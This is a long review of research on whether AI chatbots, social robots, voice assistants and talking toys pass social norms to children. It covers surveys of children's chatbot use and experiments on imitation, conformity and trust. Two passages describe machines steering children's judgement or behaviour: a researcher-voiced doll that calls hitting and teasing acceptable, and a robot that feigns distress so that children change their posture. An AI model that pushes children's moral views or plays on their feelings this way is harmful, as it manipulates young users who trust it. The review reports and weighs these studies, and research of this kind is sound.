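# How AI Systems Pass Norms to Children and Adults

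## What a norm is and how to tell that one has been passed on

A social norm is a shared rule about what people should do, such as queue at a bus stop or say "please". Norms persist because people expect others to follow them and expect disapproval for breaking them. Children learn norms from parents, teachers and one another, and adults keep learning them at work, from neighbours and through the media. Norm transmission is a lasting change in a person's norms caused by another person, a medium or a machine.

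AI systems have recently become possible sources of norms. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on text to produce language. Most current AI tutors, which teach or coach learners through dialogue, also run on LLMs. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri answer spoken requests. Social robots interact with people through speech, gaze or gesture, and talking toys are a simpler, cheaper version. Recommender systems choose and rank what each user sees, usually by predicted engagement. They can therefore affect which kinds of behaviour look common, even though they don't converse with users.

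### How many children use chatbots, and for what

The fullest US figures come from *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, which advocates for children's safety online. In March 2026, 67% of them had used a chatbot: 58% of those aged 9 to 12, 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 or 17. Under a wider definition of AI that included the summaries in search results, the share was 86%. Of these AI users, 89% had used it for fun and 85% for schoolwork. Fewer had used it for subjects on which norms bear, such as their health or body (57%), decisions about their future (49%), and feelings or personal problems (37%). Four in ten had used it to practise conversations or social skills, which is about as close as a survey question can get to whether children learn manners from AI.

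Other surveys found different totals, partly because their questions differed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) gives results from a second Common Sense survey, of 1,211 children, which asked about free time. The total in that survey was 65%, and the share rose from 36% of nine-year-olds to 73% of thirteen-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13. The JED Foundation, a mental-health charity, found that 90% of 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. British children use chatbots more than British adults do, according to *Eight in 10 UK children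 now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives Ofcom's figures as 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds over six months, against 64% of adults.

Estimates of emotional use vary much more. In the Pew survey, 12% of teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026). They found that 19.2% had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The 37% in the Common Sense survey works out at a little under a third of all the children asked. In the JED survey, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or coping. Much of this variation probably comes from wording,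 since "discussing your feelings" covers more than "emotional support", and a single figure for "children who confide in AI" would be misleading.

Whom children would ask first may be a better guide to influence, and it depends on the subject. Common Sense Media found that for feelings and personal problems, 56% would first go to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. For homework, 23% would ask a chatbot first, rising to 38% among those aged 16 or 17.

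All of this measures exposure, but a child can use a chatbot every day without learning a norm from it. Finding out whether she has learned one requires a definition of a norm.

### What makes a rule a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential definition in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it exists and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation), and they must believe that enough others think they should follow it and may punish them if they do not (a normative expectation). A person who loses either expectation no longer prefers to follow the rule.

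Social psychologists distinguish between descriptive norms, which are beliefs about what most people in a group do, and injunctive norms, which are beliefs about what most of them approve or disapprove of. Either kind of belief can be mistaken.

If a six-year-old says "please" to the voice assistant in the kitchen, we can find out whether she is following a norm by asking what would make her stop. If the word is a habit, she says it because she always has, and nothing about other people would make her stop. If it is a personal preference, she will stop when she tires of it, and meanwhile she won't mind that her brother is rude to the device. If she holds a factual belief that the device answers only people who say "please", one rude request that works will change her mind. If she has a moral conviction that rudeness is wrong, she will keep saying it even in a household where nobody else does.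 She is following a norm if she says it because that is how people in her family ask for things and because her parents would mind if she didn't. In that case, she will stop if she is persuaded that everyone else has stopped and nobody cares.

The same five explanations would be possible if the child's grandmother took the assistant's place. The question about AI is whether what happens between the child and the device can change how she thinks people should speak to each other.

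Because a norm depends on beliefs about others, a machine could change one without arguing for anything, just by altering what people think is common. In the Pew survey, McClain and colleagues asked teenagers how often students at their school use chatbots to cheat. 59% thought it happened at least somewhat often, as did 76% of those who had used chatbots for their own schoolwork. This belief is a descriptive norm, but the survey can't show whether using chatbots strengthens it or holding it makes teenagers more likely to use them. Users may also see more cheating, or find it comforting to think that everyone does it. The answers to this question also don't show whether teenagers think their classmates approve of cheating.

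In their review of the developmental research, *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) use weather forecasts to explain the difference between the two kinds of expectation. When a forecast fails, the forecaster corrects the forecast. When somebody jumps a queue, the people waiting blame the queue-jumper rather than change their expectations about queues. Schmidt and Rakoczy add that a norm, unlike a preference, applies to anyone in the relevant situation, and that what is right depends on the situation, as using your hands is right in handball and wrong in football. They count moral rules as norms, whereas Bicchieri treats them separately because people follow them whatever others do. This disagreement matters less than it might seem for measuring transmission, because on both accounts somebody who has taken on a social norm has expectations of other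 people, which a researcher can look for.

### How children learn norms from people

Young children already distinguish between kinds of rules. In a standard interview, researchers ask a child about two school rules, one requiring uniforms and one against hitting other pupils. Children usually agree that both hold. The researchers then ask whether each rule would still apply if the teacher dropped it, or in another country. BOLD's *Young children don’t blindly adopt adult norms* reports that preschoolers insist the rule against hitting would still apply but accept that the uniform rule could change. Psychologists call the first kind of rule moral and the second conventional. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, children also criticise members of their own group more than outsiders for breaking an arbitrary game rule, but hold both groups equally to moral rules.

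Saying "please" is a convention, but the consideration for others behind it is moral. A voice assistant presumably has no feelings to hurt, so a child who learns the word from one might learn the convention without the reason for it. This is a guess, since the interviews concern rules among people.

A child may know that something is "not allowed" without feeling bound by it, so interviews alone can't show that she has taken on a norm. Her behavior alone can't show it either, since a toddler who moves a pawn one square forward may be playing chess or just pushing a piece of wood. Schmidt and Rakoczy therefore put most weight on protest. If a child objects when somebody else does the thing differently, and has nothing to gain by objecting, she is treating the rule as binding on others as well as herself. Silence is harder to interpret, because she may simply be shy.

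Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, used children's protests to test how little it takes for a child to infer a rule. They tested 48 three-year-olds from daycare centres in a German city, in three groups of 16. Each child saw an adult take some objects out of a bag and do something pointless with them, such as pushing one along with a piece of wood held in a particular way. In the first group, the adult taught the action, making eye contact and saying "Look!". In the second, a stranger at a separate table did it on purpose, as if inventing it on the spot, and ignored the child. In the third, the stranger made the same movement by accident and said "Oops!". A puppet that had been "asleep" throughout then came back and got the same result by a different method.

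In each of four such trials, a child scored a point if she treated the adult's way as the standard. Saying "You should not do it this way!", showing the puppet how to do it and telling on it to the experimenter all counted. The average score out of four was 1.56 after teaching, 1.13 after the deliberate action and 0.38 after the accident. A second experiment with another 48 children used junk from a rubbish bag, such as a damaged snail shell and a crumpled piece of paper, so that the objects did not suggest a proper use. The averages fell to 0.94, 0.81 and 0.19, with the same pattern. Teaching did not produce reliably more protest than watching a stranger act deliberately in either experiment.

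Researchers often express differences like these as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the averages of the two groups and s is their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the first experiment, the deliberate and accidental groups differ by 0.75 of a point and the pooled standard deviation is about 1.17, so d is about 0.64. In the second, d is about 0.71. Both effects are between medium and large, but each group had only 16 children, and the 95% confidence interval for the first d runs from just below zero to about 1.35. The main statistical test that Schmidt and colleagues reported combined the taught and deliberate groups and compared them with the accidental group. The evidence that a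 single unexplained action is enough therefore comes mostly from the pattern appearing in both experiments. d measures the difference only at the time of testing, and even a large difference can disappear by the next day.

Even after teaching, children protested in fewer than half of the trials. Schmidt and colleagues also acknowledge that children cannot be reading a rule into everything adults do. Children seem to infer a rule when an action is deliberate and has no visible purpose, because the best remaining explanation is that "this is how one does it." For machines, whether the action seems deliberate may be what matters most. A child who does not think a robot means to do anything might have no reason to infer a rule from its actions, and the experiments on copying from robots bear on this.

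Seeing several people do the same thing also suggests a rule. In *Is the majority always right?*, Hardecker, Vreden and Alcan (2023) showed 180 children aged four and five videos of other children dropping balls into a box with three coloured tubes. Some saw three children all choose the same tube. Others also saw a fourth child, before or after those three, drop three balls into a different tube, so that both tubes were used equally often. A control group saw only two children, who chose different tubes. Children who saw the unanimous videos mostly copied the majority and protested when a puppet chose another tube, but those who also saw the dissenter did less of both. If that holds more widely, it matters for how AI systems affect whole populations, because a system that gives millions of children the same answer shows them no dissenter.

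The experimenter told every child that playing the game "correctly" would win a surprise, which hinted that a correct way existed. Because all the groups heard this hint, it cannot explain the differences between them, but it may have made protest more common overall.

Later studies have cast doubt on the view of Jean Piaget, who founded the study of moral development, that young children take rules from adults and regard them as always valid. BOLD describes a study in which children aged four to seven watched videos of a sorting game. When one child or an adult had made the rules, viewers thought only that person could change them. When the group had agreed on the rules, younger viewers thought any of the players could change them, and older ones thought nobody could. Schmidt and Rakoczy report an experiment in which three-year-olds enforced a new game rule if everyone present had agreed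 to it, but not if anyone had objected, even when 90% were in favour.

Five-year-olds also make up their own rules. In another experiment in the same review, children had to work out together how to operate an apparatus to get a reward, and they settled on rules about who did what. When new partners arrived who did not know the game, the children taught them these rules as general facts, in the form "One should do it this way!", rather than renegotiating them. The newcomers learned the rules without learning that the children had invented them. A child could pass on a rule from a machine in the same way, and a study of only the machine's direct users would miss this.

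### Four tests of transmission

A child who has said "please" to the assistant for a week has changed her behaviour. Four further questions help establish whether she has also acquired a norm.

*Independence* means that the change lasts without the source. People often go along with others who are watching them. This is conformity, and it need not involve internalisation, which is accepting the norm as one's own. Hardecker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which four-year-olds followed a majority more often when they answered in public than in private. The private answers are better evidence of what the children believed. For the six-year-old, the test is whether she still says "please" when the device is unplugged and her parents are in another room.

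*Persistence* means that the change lasts. Only a second measurement, weeks or months later, can show this. The most demanding claim of this kind is that childhood use of AI shapes adult judgement. Nobody can yet have tested that in full for chatbots, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a child who was nine then is thirteen now.

*Extension* means that the person applies the rule to new cases. The girl might start saying "please" to the baker, for example. Researchers have to choose the new cases with care, because norms apply to particular situations. If she has understood "please" as a rule for talking to devices and doesn't say it to the baker, she has still learned a rule, but a narrower one than the researcher had in mind.

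One test is *enforcement*, or whether the person holds others to the rule. If she tells her brother off for leaving out the word, habit and preference become poor explanations for her own use of it. She may still hold only a factual belief, and be warning him that the device won't answer without the word. Schmidt and colleagues dealt with this problem by making the puppet's method work as well as the adult's, so the children had no practical reason to correct the puppet.

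A result can meet one of these tests and fail another. *From imitation to implementation* reports an experiment with 120 two- and three-year-olds. Some of the children watched an adult enforce a rule, and afterwards both age groups protested more when somebody repeated the action the adult had objected to. When somebody broke the rule in a new way, only the three-year-olds protested. The two-year-olds therefore met the test of enforcement but not the test of extension, perhaps because they had learned to object to one particular act without learning the rule that made it wrong.

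More often, a study runs only a few of the tests. The three-year-olds enforced the norm when they corrected the puppet, which had never seen the original action. But the adult who had modelled the action was still in the room, the objects were the same, and everything happened in a single session. The experiment doesn't show that the children would have corrected the puppet the next day, or with a different snail shell.

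Imagine a trial of a voice assistant that withholds its answer until the child says "please". Nearly every child would comply within a day, and the effect size (d) would be very large. If the researchers then switched the feature off and the children kept saying "please" for the rest of the afternoon, the change would pass the test of independence. It would fail the other three tests if the children had stopped a month later, had never said "please" to a person, and didn't care whether their siblings said it, and "habit" would then describe the result better than "norm".

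Researchers usually ask adults whether they would disapprove of somebody who broke the rule or recommend a penalty, rather than wait for a spontaneous protest. Asking is quicker and works for far more norms, but it has the same weakness as the interviews with children, because people can report a rule correctly without being motivated by it. Disapproval is stronger evidence when the person has to accept some loss or discomfort to express it, such as giving up money in an experiment or having an awkward moment with a colleague.

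## Imitation and conformity: what children copy from robots and talking toys

Suppose a child watches a robot tap the lid of a box twice before opening it. If she taps the lid too, she has copied an action. If the robot then answers a question wrongly and she repeats the answer, she has conformed. If she concludes that most children tap the lid, she has changed her belief about a descriptive norm. Any of these can happen without the others. She may tap the lid without thinking anyone else does, or repeat an answer she knows is wrong.

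The main experiments all predate the release of ChatGPT, so none used a toy that runs on an LLM. The robots and dolls either followed a script or were controlled by a researcher, and the children usually met them only once.

### Copying actions that do nothing

In psychology, over-imitation means copying actions that visibly do nothing to achieve the goal. One explanation is that children think the useless step must do something, since the demonstrator took it on purpose. The other explanation is social, and only it has much to do with norms. On this view, children know the step does nothing but copy it anyway, because they want to get along with the demonstrator or think this is how the task is done.

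Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues tried to tell the two apart in *Preschoolers' Motivation to Over-Imitate Humans and Robots* (2020), and to find out whether children would imitate a robot. They tested 107 German children aged five and six. Each child got a transparent box of golden marbles, which she could exchange for stickers. To take a marble out, she had to open a flap and reach in with a magnetic rod. The box also had a lever and a button that visibly had no effect on the marbles.

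In the first trial, the child watched a video in which either a woman or Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, moved the lever, pressed the button and then took out a marble. In the second, the same model took out the marble without using the lever or button. In the third, the model used both again. After each video, the experimenter told the child to get a marble however they liked, and left the room. Children scored one point for using the lever and one for pressing the button. The 44 children in a comparison group, who saw no video, averaged 0.39 out of 2.

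| Model | Trial 1 (lever and button shown) | Trial 2 (marble only) | Trial 3 (lever and button shown again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (29 children) | 1.45 | 0.52 | 1.48 |
| Robot (34 children) | 1.53 | 0.65 | 1.62 |

In the first trial, a child might press the button because she thinks the marble won't come out otherwise. By the end of the second, she has seen the model get a marble without it, and most of the children had done so themselves. If her reasons were practical, she should leave the button alone in the third trial, but the scores went back up to where they had started. Some children clearly knew the short way, because they took a marble out directly, put it back, and went through the lever and button before taking it out again.

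The third trial is therefore evidence against a simple mistake about how the box works, but it doesn't establish which social motive the children had, or even that their motive was purely social. Schleihauf and colleagues point out that the children had just seen that the model knew the short way too, so they may have thought it had a good reason for taking the long one. In a later experiment with 89 preschoolers, *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), Schleihauf and Hoehl had children watch one person help somebody and another do wrong. The children at first copied the useless actions of both equally, and preferred the helper only once they knew that the task had more than one solution. This suggests that copying starts as a habit and becomes a social choice once children know there is another way, as they did in the third trial.

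Children imitated the robot about as much as they imitated the woman, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the third trial, 31 of the 34 children who watched the robot used the lever, the button or both. Compared with the group that saw no video, this is a very large effect (d of about 1.8, calculated from the published counts). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between robot and woman in that trial runs from a quarter of a point in the woman's favour to half a point in the robot's, so a modest advantage for humans remains possible. The woman had also learned to move like the robot, which may have made her an odder model than an adult moving normally.

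Other studies have found a larger advantage for people over robots, at least with younger children. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review of work with infants and toddlers, reports that toddlers imitate robots but imitate humans more often. Araguas, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children*, compared the robot Nao with a woman as a teacher for 62 French children aged three to six. The children did about equally well with either at naming body parts and recognising emotions from posture. But when they had to repeat a sequence of movements, performance improved more steeply with age in the group taught by the woman. The children were asked to copy the movements, so the study tests learning from robots more than over-imitation.

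Children may infer a rule from a robot's action only if they think the robot meant it. In the video, Nao greeted the child, said it would take out a marble and asked whether the child was watching. Some children waved back. When asked afterwards whether the robot was alive, a third said yes and just over half said no. These answers are hard to interpret, since about one in six of the children who had watched the woman said she wasn't alive. But children evidently don't need to be sure a robot is alive before they copy it.

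### Giving the same wrong answer

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People who do this task alone hardly ever make mistakes. But each volunteer answered after several people who were secretly working for Asch and who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. On those 12 trials, the volunteers went along with the group about a third of the time.

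In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with three Nao robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop. Sixty adults did the task, 20 alone, 20 with three other people and 20 with the three robots. Adults tested with other people were less accurate on the critical trials, and 83% of their errors matched the group's answer. The robots had no detectable effect on the adults. The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school near Plymouth, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. According to the University of Plymouth, the children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, and 74% of the wrong answers matched the robots'.

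To work out how often children actually repeated a robot's error, we need to know which trials these figures cover. The paper gives the 74% for critical trials only, with a chi-squared statistic of 14.785. That statistic tests whether the errors split evenly between the two wrong lines. For *n* errors, of which a share *p* matched the robots, it is

χ² = n(2p − 1)²

The published figures fit 65 errors, of which 48 matched. Twenty-two children answering 12 critical trials each gave 264 answers, so 65 errors means a score of 75%, and the 75% must also refer to critical trials. The children therefore repeated the robots' mistake in 48 of 264 answers, or about 18 in every 100. (Multiplying the rounded figures, 25% by 74%, gives 18.5.)

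The robots didn't cause all 48 matches. Children working alone got about 13 answers in 100 wrong, and if their errors split evenly, six or seven would have matched the robots' answer by chance. The robots' answers therefore probably account for about 12 matches in 100, or on average between one and two of each child's 12 critical trials. Children may also have differed widely, since four who copied the robots on every critical trial could have produced all 48 matches.

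Accuracy didn't fall on the trials where the robots answered correctly, so the children weren't simply distracted by having robots at the table. Vollmer and colleagues didn't test children alongside other children, which would have required training child actors. Their results show that robots can sway children, but it is unknown whether children follow robots as readily as they follow classmates.

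The title's claim that "adults resist" also needs qualifying. In *Adults still can't resist* (2022), Qin, Chen and colleagues argued that the setting made the finding incomplete, and reported that a robot placed in a group of people could make adults conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, summarises earlier research showing that adults conform less to robots than to people on simple visual tasks, but rely on robots more when the answer is uncertain, as in judging somebody's emotions. Questions about how to behave are often uncertain too, so a test with an obvious right answer may underestimate a robot's influence.

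The experiment may instead overestimate how much robots influence children, at least in any lasting way, because the children may have repeated the robots' answers without believing them. They answered aloud, and the robots occasionally turned to look at them. Asch's volunteers tended to resist the group when they could write their answers privately, and a single dissenter sharply reduced conformity. The children had neither privacy nor a dissenter.

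### Beliefs about what other children do

The most direct evidence on norms comes from *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (Peter, Kühne and Barco, 2021), in which 61 children aged eight to ten each took turns with a robot in a game against a computer. After each of four rounds, the child and the robot could give stickers away. Some children played with a generous robot, and others with one that gave away less.

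Children with the generous robot gave away more stickers. They also thought sharing was more common among other children, which is a descriptive norm. The effect on whether children gave any stickers appeared only in the first round, while the effect on how many they gave was clearest in the last.

It is odd that this works, because a robot's generosity is poor evidence about children. Perhaps the children treated the robot as something like another child, or took its behaviour as a hint about what players of the game normally do. The robot may also have changed the children's behaviour first, and their beliefs about others only as a result. A child who has just given away a lot of stickers may suppose that others would do the same, because people often judge what is common by what they do themselves. Asking children what others would do before they take their own first turn would help to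 separate these explanations.

Because the study compared two robots and had no group that played without one, we can't tell whether the generous robot made children more generous or the other made them less generous. The second possibility matters just as much to a parent or a toy company. The reported effect on beliefs was on descriptive norms (what people do), not injunctive ones (what people should do).

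Robots and virtual characters do not reliably make people more helpful or generous. *Towards prosocial design* (Oliveira, Arriaga and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies, of which 52% reported an increase in such behaviour, 26% had mixed results and 22% found no effect.

### A doll that approves of hitting

*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a machine could push children towards behaviour that adults discourage, unlike sharing stickers. The machine was My Friend Cayla, a commercial talking doll with a small girl's voice, and a researcher controlled its speech through a phone app. Forty children aged four to ten judged five acts as "OK" or "not OK". Two broke moral rules (teasing and hitting another child), and three broke conventions, such as standing up during story time. One group then played noughts and crosses with the doll and another played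 with an adult. Both groups judged the acts again after hearing their partner call each one OK. A third group judged the acts twice with no partner.

The adult made children more likely to change their minds about the conventions, but had no clear effect on the moral questions. The doll made them more likely to change their minds about the moral questions, but had no clear effect on the conventions. This is surprising, because children normally hold on to moral rules more firmly than conventions. On this evidence, a doll could persuade some children that hitting is acceptable.

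I would not put much weight on that result. Only 12 children had the doll. The p-value for its effect on moral judgements was 0.033, and Williams and colleagues reported six such comparisons. Under the strictest common correction for six comparisons, only the adult's effect on all the questions together remains significant. The doll's effect also differed little between the two kinds of question. It was significant for only one of them, but that doesn't show that the effects were different.

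In the second half of the experiment, the doll did not seem to persuade children to break a rule. A researcher gave each child a box containing a treat, asked them not to look inside, and left for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look. Of 31 children, eight opened the box, and six of those were with the adult. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, slightly longer than children whom nobody encouraged. One boy enforced the researcher's rule on the doll, moving the box out of its reach and telling it, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty."

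### Whether a habit learned from a machine reaches people

Parents worry less about dolls that approve of hitting than about children who order Alexa around and then speak to people the same way. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, used an invented word to study whether habits learned with a device carry over in this way. An animated character on a tablet told 22 children aged five to ten that it sometimes spoke very slowly, and that they could say "bungo" to speed it up. All of them learned to do so. The children could not have learned the word anywhere else, so any later use of it had to come from the experiment.

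A second character then slowed down without mentioning the word, and 17 of the 22 children (77%) said "bungo". Next, the child's parent, whom the researchers had briefed, began to speak slowly during a chat, and 13 of 19 children (68%) used the word. When a researcher the child had just met asked questions at the same slow pace, only four of 22 (18%) did. Most of the others waited politely for the sentence to end, some visibly trying not to laugh. Parents repeated the exercise at home, and 11 of 20 (55%) reported that their child had said "bungo" there too.

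The word carried over easily, but the children were choosy about where they used it. They said it matter-of-factly to the characters, while 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent were being playful. Several families described it as an inside joke, and one girl laughed that her father, who hadn't been in the study, didn't understand. This should somewhat reassure parents whose children are curt with Alexa. By five or so, children talk differently to strangers, parents and machines, and they have to fit a new phrase from a machine into those habits.

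The experiment probably makes carry-over look more common than it would be in ordinary life, because the parent's drawl unmistakably imitated the machine. One child protested, "You're turning into the robots!" Also, "bungo" is a word for getting something done, and nobody thinks people *should* say it or disapproves of a child who doesn't. A curt tone learned over two years of daily use might spread differently, partly because the child wouldn't notice she had learned it.

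### Robots that correct children

Some researchers have started to use children's social feelings towards robots to change how the children behave. *The Child-Robot Relational Norm Intervention to Promote Correct Handwriting Posture for Children* (Wang, Tozadore and Bruno, 2025) describes a robot built to act mildly distressed whenever a child slouches over her handwriting. *Co-designing a Child-Robot Relational Norm Intervention to Regulate Children's Handwriting Posture* (2024) explains that the approach relies on children's reluctance to inconvenience others. The robot gives no instructions, and the child corrects her posture to stop bothering it.

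Wang and colleagues followed five children over several sessions and, in a study of 29, compared a robot's displays of distress at poor posture with direct reminders. Children kept up the better posture longer when the robot acted distressed. The method relies on a norm the child already has, that one shouldn't upset others, and applies it to a machine that presumably can't be upset. It may be a good way to improve posture without teaching the child any rule about it. She may have learned only that slouching makes this robot act distressed. If so, she will probably slouch again at a desk without the robot, and a study of norm transmission would have to check whether she does.

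### Obeying the experimenter, or playing along

In all these experiments, the children may have been responding to the adults who ran them rather than to the robots. An adult brought the robot into the room, treated it as worth listening to and set the task. A seven-year-old might reasonably conclude that she is supposed to do what the robot does, or she might see the session as a game in which copying the robot is the fun part.

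The idea that children copy to please the experimenter is weakest for the puzzle box, where the experimenter turned her back during the videos and left the room while the child had a turn. *Social Learning in the Real-World* offers further evidence against it, though with human models. Children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment saw somebody open a box with unnecessary steps. Of 100 people, 84 performed at least some of those steps, compared with 18 of 121 who had seen no demonstration. People therefore over-imitate even without an experimenter to please. Still, the experimenter in the robot study had played a game with each child beforehand and told the child to watch the video carefully, and Schleihauf and colleagues accept that this may have added to the children's motivation.

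The line-judging results are more open to the objection that the robots got their authority from the adult experimenter, who made eye contact with each robot during the instructions, used its name and treated it as a fellow participant. Vollmer and colleagues reply that this makes little difference, since real robots will also belong to somebody. That is a fair point about influence in general, because a talking toy usually comes from a parent and a classroom robot from a school. The source of that authority matters more for norm transmission, because a child who follows the robot for the teacher's sake may stop when she learns that the teacher disagrees with it. A researcher could test this by having the experimenter say, before the lines appear, that the robots often get things wrong.

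With the doll, playing along is the most plausible explanation. Williams and colleagues suggest that some children were testing Cayla. One child heard the doll approve of teasing, stared at it and answered "not OK". When the doll also approved of the next act, the child looked at it again and switched to "OK" for the remaining acts. The doll may have persuaded the child, but the child may equally have been finding out what happens when she agrees with a doll that says outrageous things.

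### How the results fare on the four tests

Judged by independence, persistence, extension and enforcement, the experiments establish much less than their titles suggest.

| Study | Independence | Persistence | Extension | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schleihauf and colleagues (puzzle box) | Partly: child alone, straight after the video | No: copying fell when the model changed method | Not tested | Not tested |
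| Vollmer and colleagues (lines) | Not tested: robots present | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Peter, Kühne and Barco (stickers) | Not tested: robot present | Four rounds of one game | Partly: beliefs about other children | Not tested |
| Williams and colleagues (doll) | Not tested: doll present | Not tested | Not tested | Only of adults' rules, against the doll |
| Hiniker and colleagues ("bungo") | Yes: tablet character gone | About a day | To parents, rarely to a stranger | Not tested |

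The puzzle box is marked "no" for persistence because of its second trial. Most children stopped using the lever and button as soon as the model did, and started again when the model did. Someone who had learned "this is how one gets a marble" should have been slower to stop. The children in the study seem instead to have copied whatever the model had done last.

The blanks under enforcement would be the easiest to fill, because researchers could reuse the puppet test with a puppet that takes the marble directly or keeps all its stickers.

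### Toys that hold a conversation

LLM toys could influence children more than Snap, Crackle and Pop did, because they can respond to what a child says and keep the conversation going for months, which might make them more like a friend. But they could also have less influence, because the three robots insisted on answers that the child thought were wrong, and a toy designed to be agreeable will seldom do that.

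No published experiment appears to repeat any of these studies with an LLM toy. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports that companies have sold millions of AI toys as educational companions, although there is almost no research on how such toys affect young children's neurodevelopment. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) finds similarly thin evidence on children's relationships with AI. The University of Cambridge describes its year-long project, which published its first report in March 2026, as the first systematic study of how these toys may influence children up to age five. According to CHIA, a Cambridge research centre, the researchers watched children play and found that the toys could support language development but often misunderstood children, coped badly with pretend play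 and reacted inappropriately to their emotions. Such observation can't establish whether a toy changed what a child thinks is right.

In the observations so far, children do push back against AI toys. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), they quizzed an AI toy, teased it and sometimes insulted it. When a boy named Elias tried to get rid of the toy by telling it to "go to pre-K", it kept offering stories and games. The toy responded to mockery as if it were friendly, without the disapproval a classmate would have shown. If children learn norms partly from how others react when they break them, a toy that never objects could weaken their expectation that people will disapprove of rudeness. That is only a guess, and the children who kept "bungo" for their parents suggest that many would not expect people to be as tolerant as the toy.

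Children also have their own norms. For *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), researchers asked young children to design AI toys and say how the toys should behave. Of 71 children, 41 wanted the toy to be civil, for example by not swearing or bullying, and 27 said it mustn't hurt or upset anyone. These rules varied little with the type of toy, but the abilities children imagined varied a great deal.

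## Selective trust: when children believe a machine

The children who repeated three robots' wrong answers about the length of a line could see the right answer for themselves. But children often ask chatbots about things they can't check so easily. A seven-year-old who asks why the sea is salty can't find out by looking, so she has to decide whether to believe whoever answers. Selective trust means basing that decision on cues such as how often somebody has been right before or how familiar they are.

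### The standard experiment

Researchers usually test selective trust by showing a child how accurate two speakers are, then having the speakers disagree. The British Psychological Society describes a version with two robots. A child watches a video of a woman asking a purple robot and an orange one to name familiar objects, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot gets the names right and the other gets them all wrong. The child then sees pictures of unfamiliar objects, including blobs of plastic, and says which robot she would ask for their names. Finally, one robot calls an object a "gobi", the other calls it a "danu", and the child says which name she thinks is right.

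Both names are made up, so the child can't already know the answer. If she ignored the robots' records, she would side with the accurate one about half the time. The researchers varied which colour of robot was accurate, so a preference for purple can't explain the results.

Children from about age four reliably prefer human speakers who have been right before, according to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*. They also prefer speakers who are older, nicer or more familiar, and these cues can compete with accuracy. Three-year-olds are less consistent, and *Shall I Trust You* cites an early study in which four-year-olds trusted selectively but three-year-olds did not.

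Some researchers show each child only one speaker, who has been right or wrong before, and test whether the child accepts new words from that speaker. This is closer to life at home, where usually nobody contradicts the tablet a child is using.

### Accuracy and age

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, used the single-speaker method with 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. At every age, children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. When the speaker had been wrong, the older children distrusted both the robot and the person, but the younger ones trusted the person more than the robot.

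*Living in a digital ecology* (Geng, Zeng and Huang, 2025) found a similar double standard among 180 Chinese preschoolers, whose average age was just over four. Each child learned new words from a voice assistant, a robot or a person that had been either accurate or inaccurate. Children believed the voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and doubted those that had been inaccurate, but they trusted people in both cases.

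Young children therefore seem to hold machines to a stricter standard than people. This may be sensible, since the adults a four-year-old knows are usually right about words, and an adult who calls a hairbrush a ball is probably joking. But the children fully trusted accurate machines, so the stricter standard protects them only from machines that make obvious mistakes.

*Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) examines preschoolers' trust in informants who gestured without speaking. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot, although it showed few signs of having a mind. These findings come from a conference abstract that gives no sample sizes, so they are best read as support for the Singaporean result.

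In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed online videos of a human and a robot naming objects to 111 children aged three to six. In some pairs both were reliable, and in others only the human or only the robot was. Children generally trusted whichever had been right, but when both had been right they tended to prefer the robot. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that this preference was stronger among the younger children, while older ones leaned more towards the human.

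That is roughly the reverse of the age pattern in Singapore. Perhaps children find a robot in a video exciting, and Dolan mentions novelty as a possible explanation. The studies also differ in whether children had to choose between two speakers. It is too early to say whether three-year-olds in general prefer people or robots. There is better evidence that a machine's record matters even to them.

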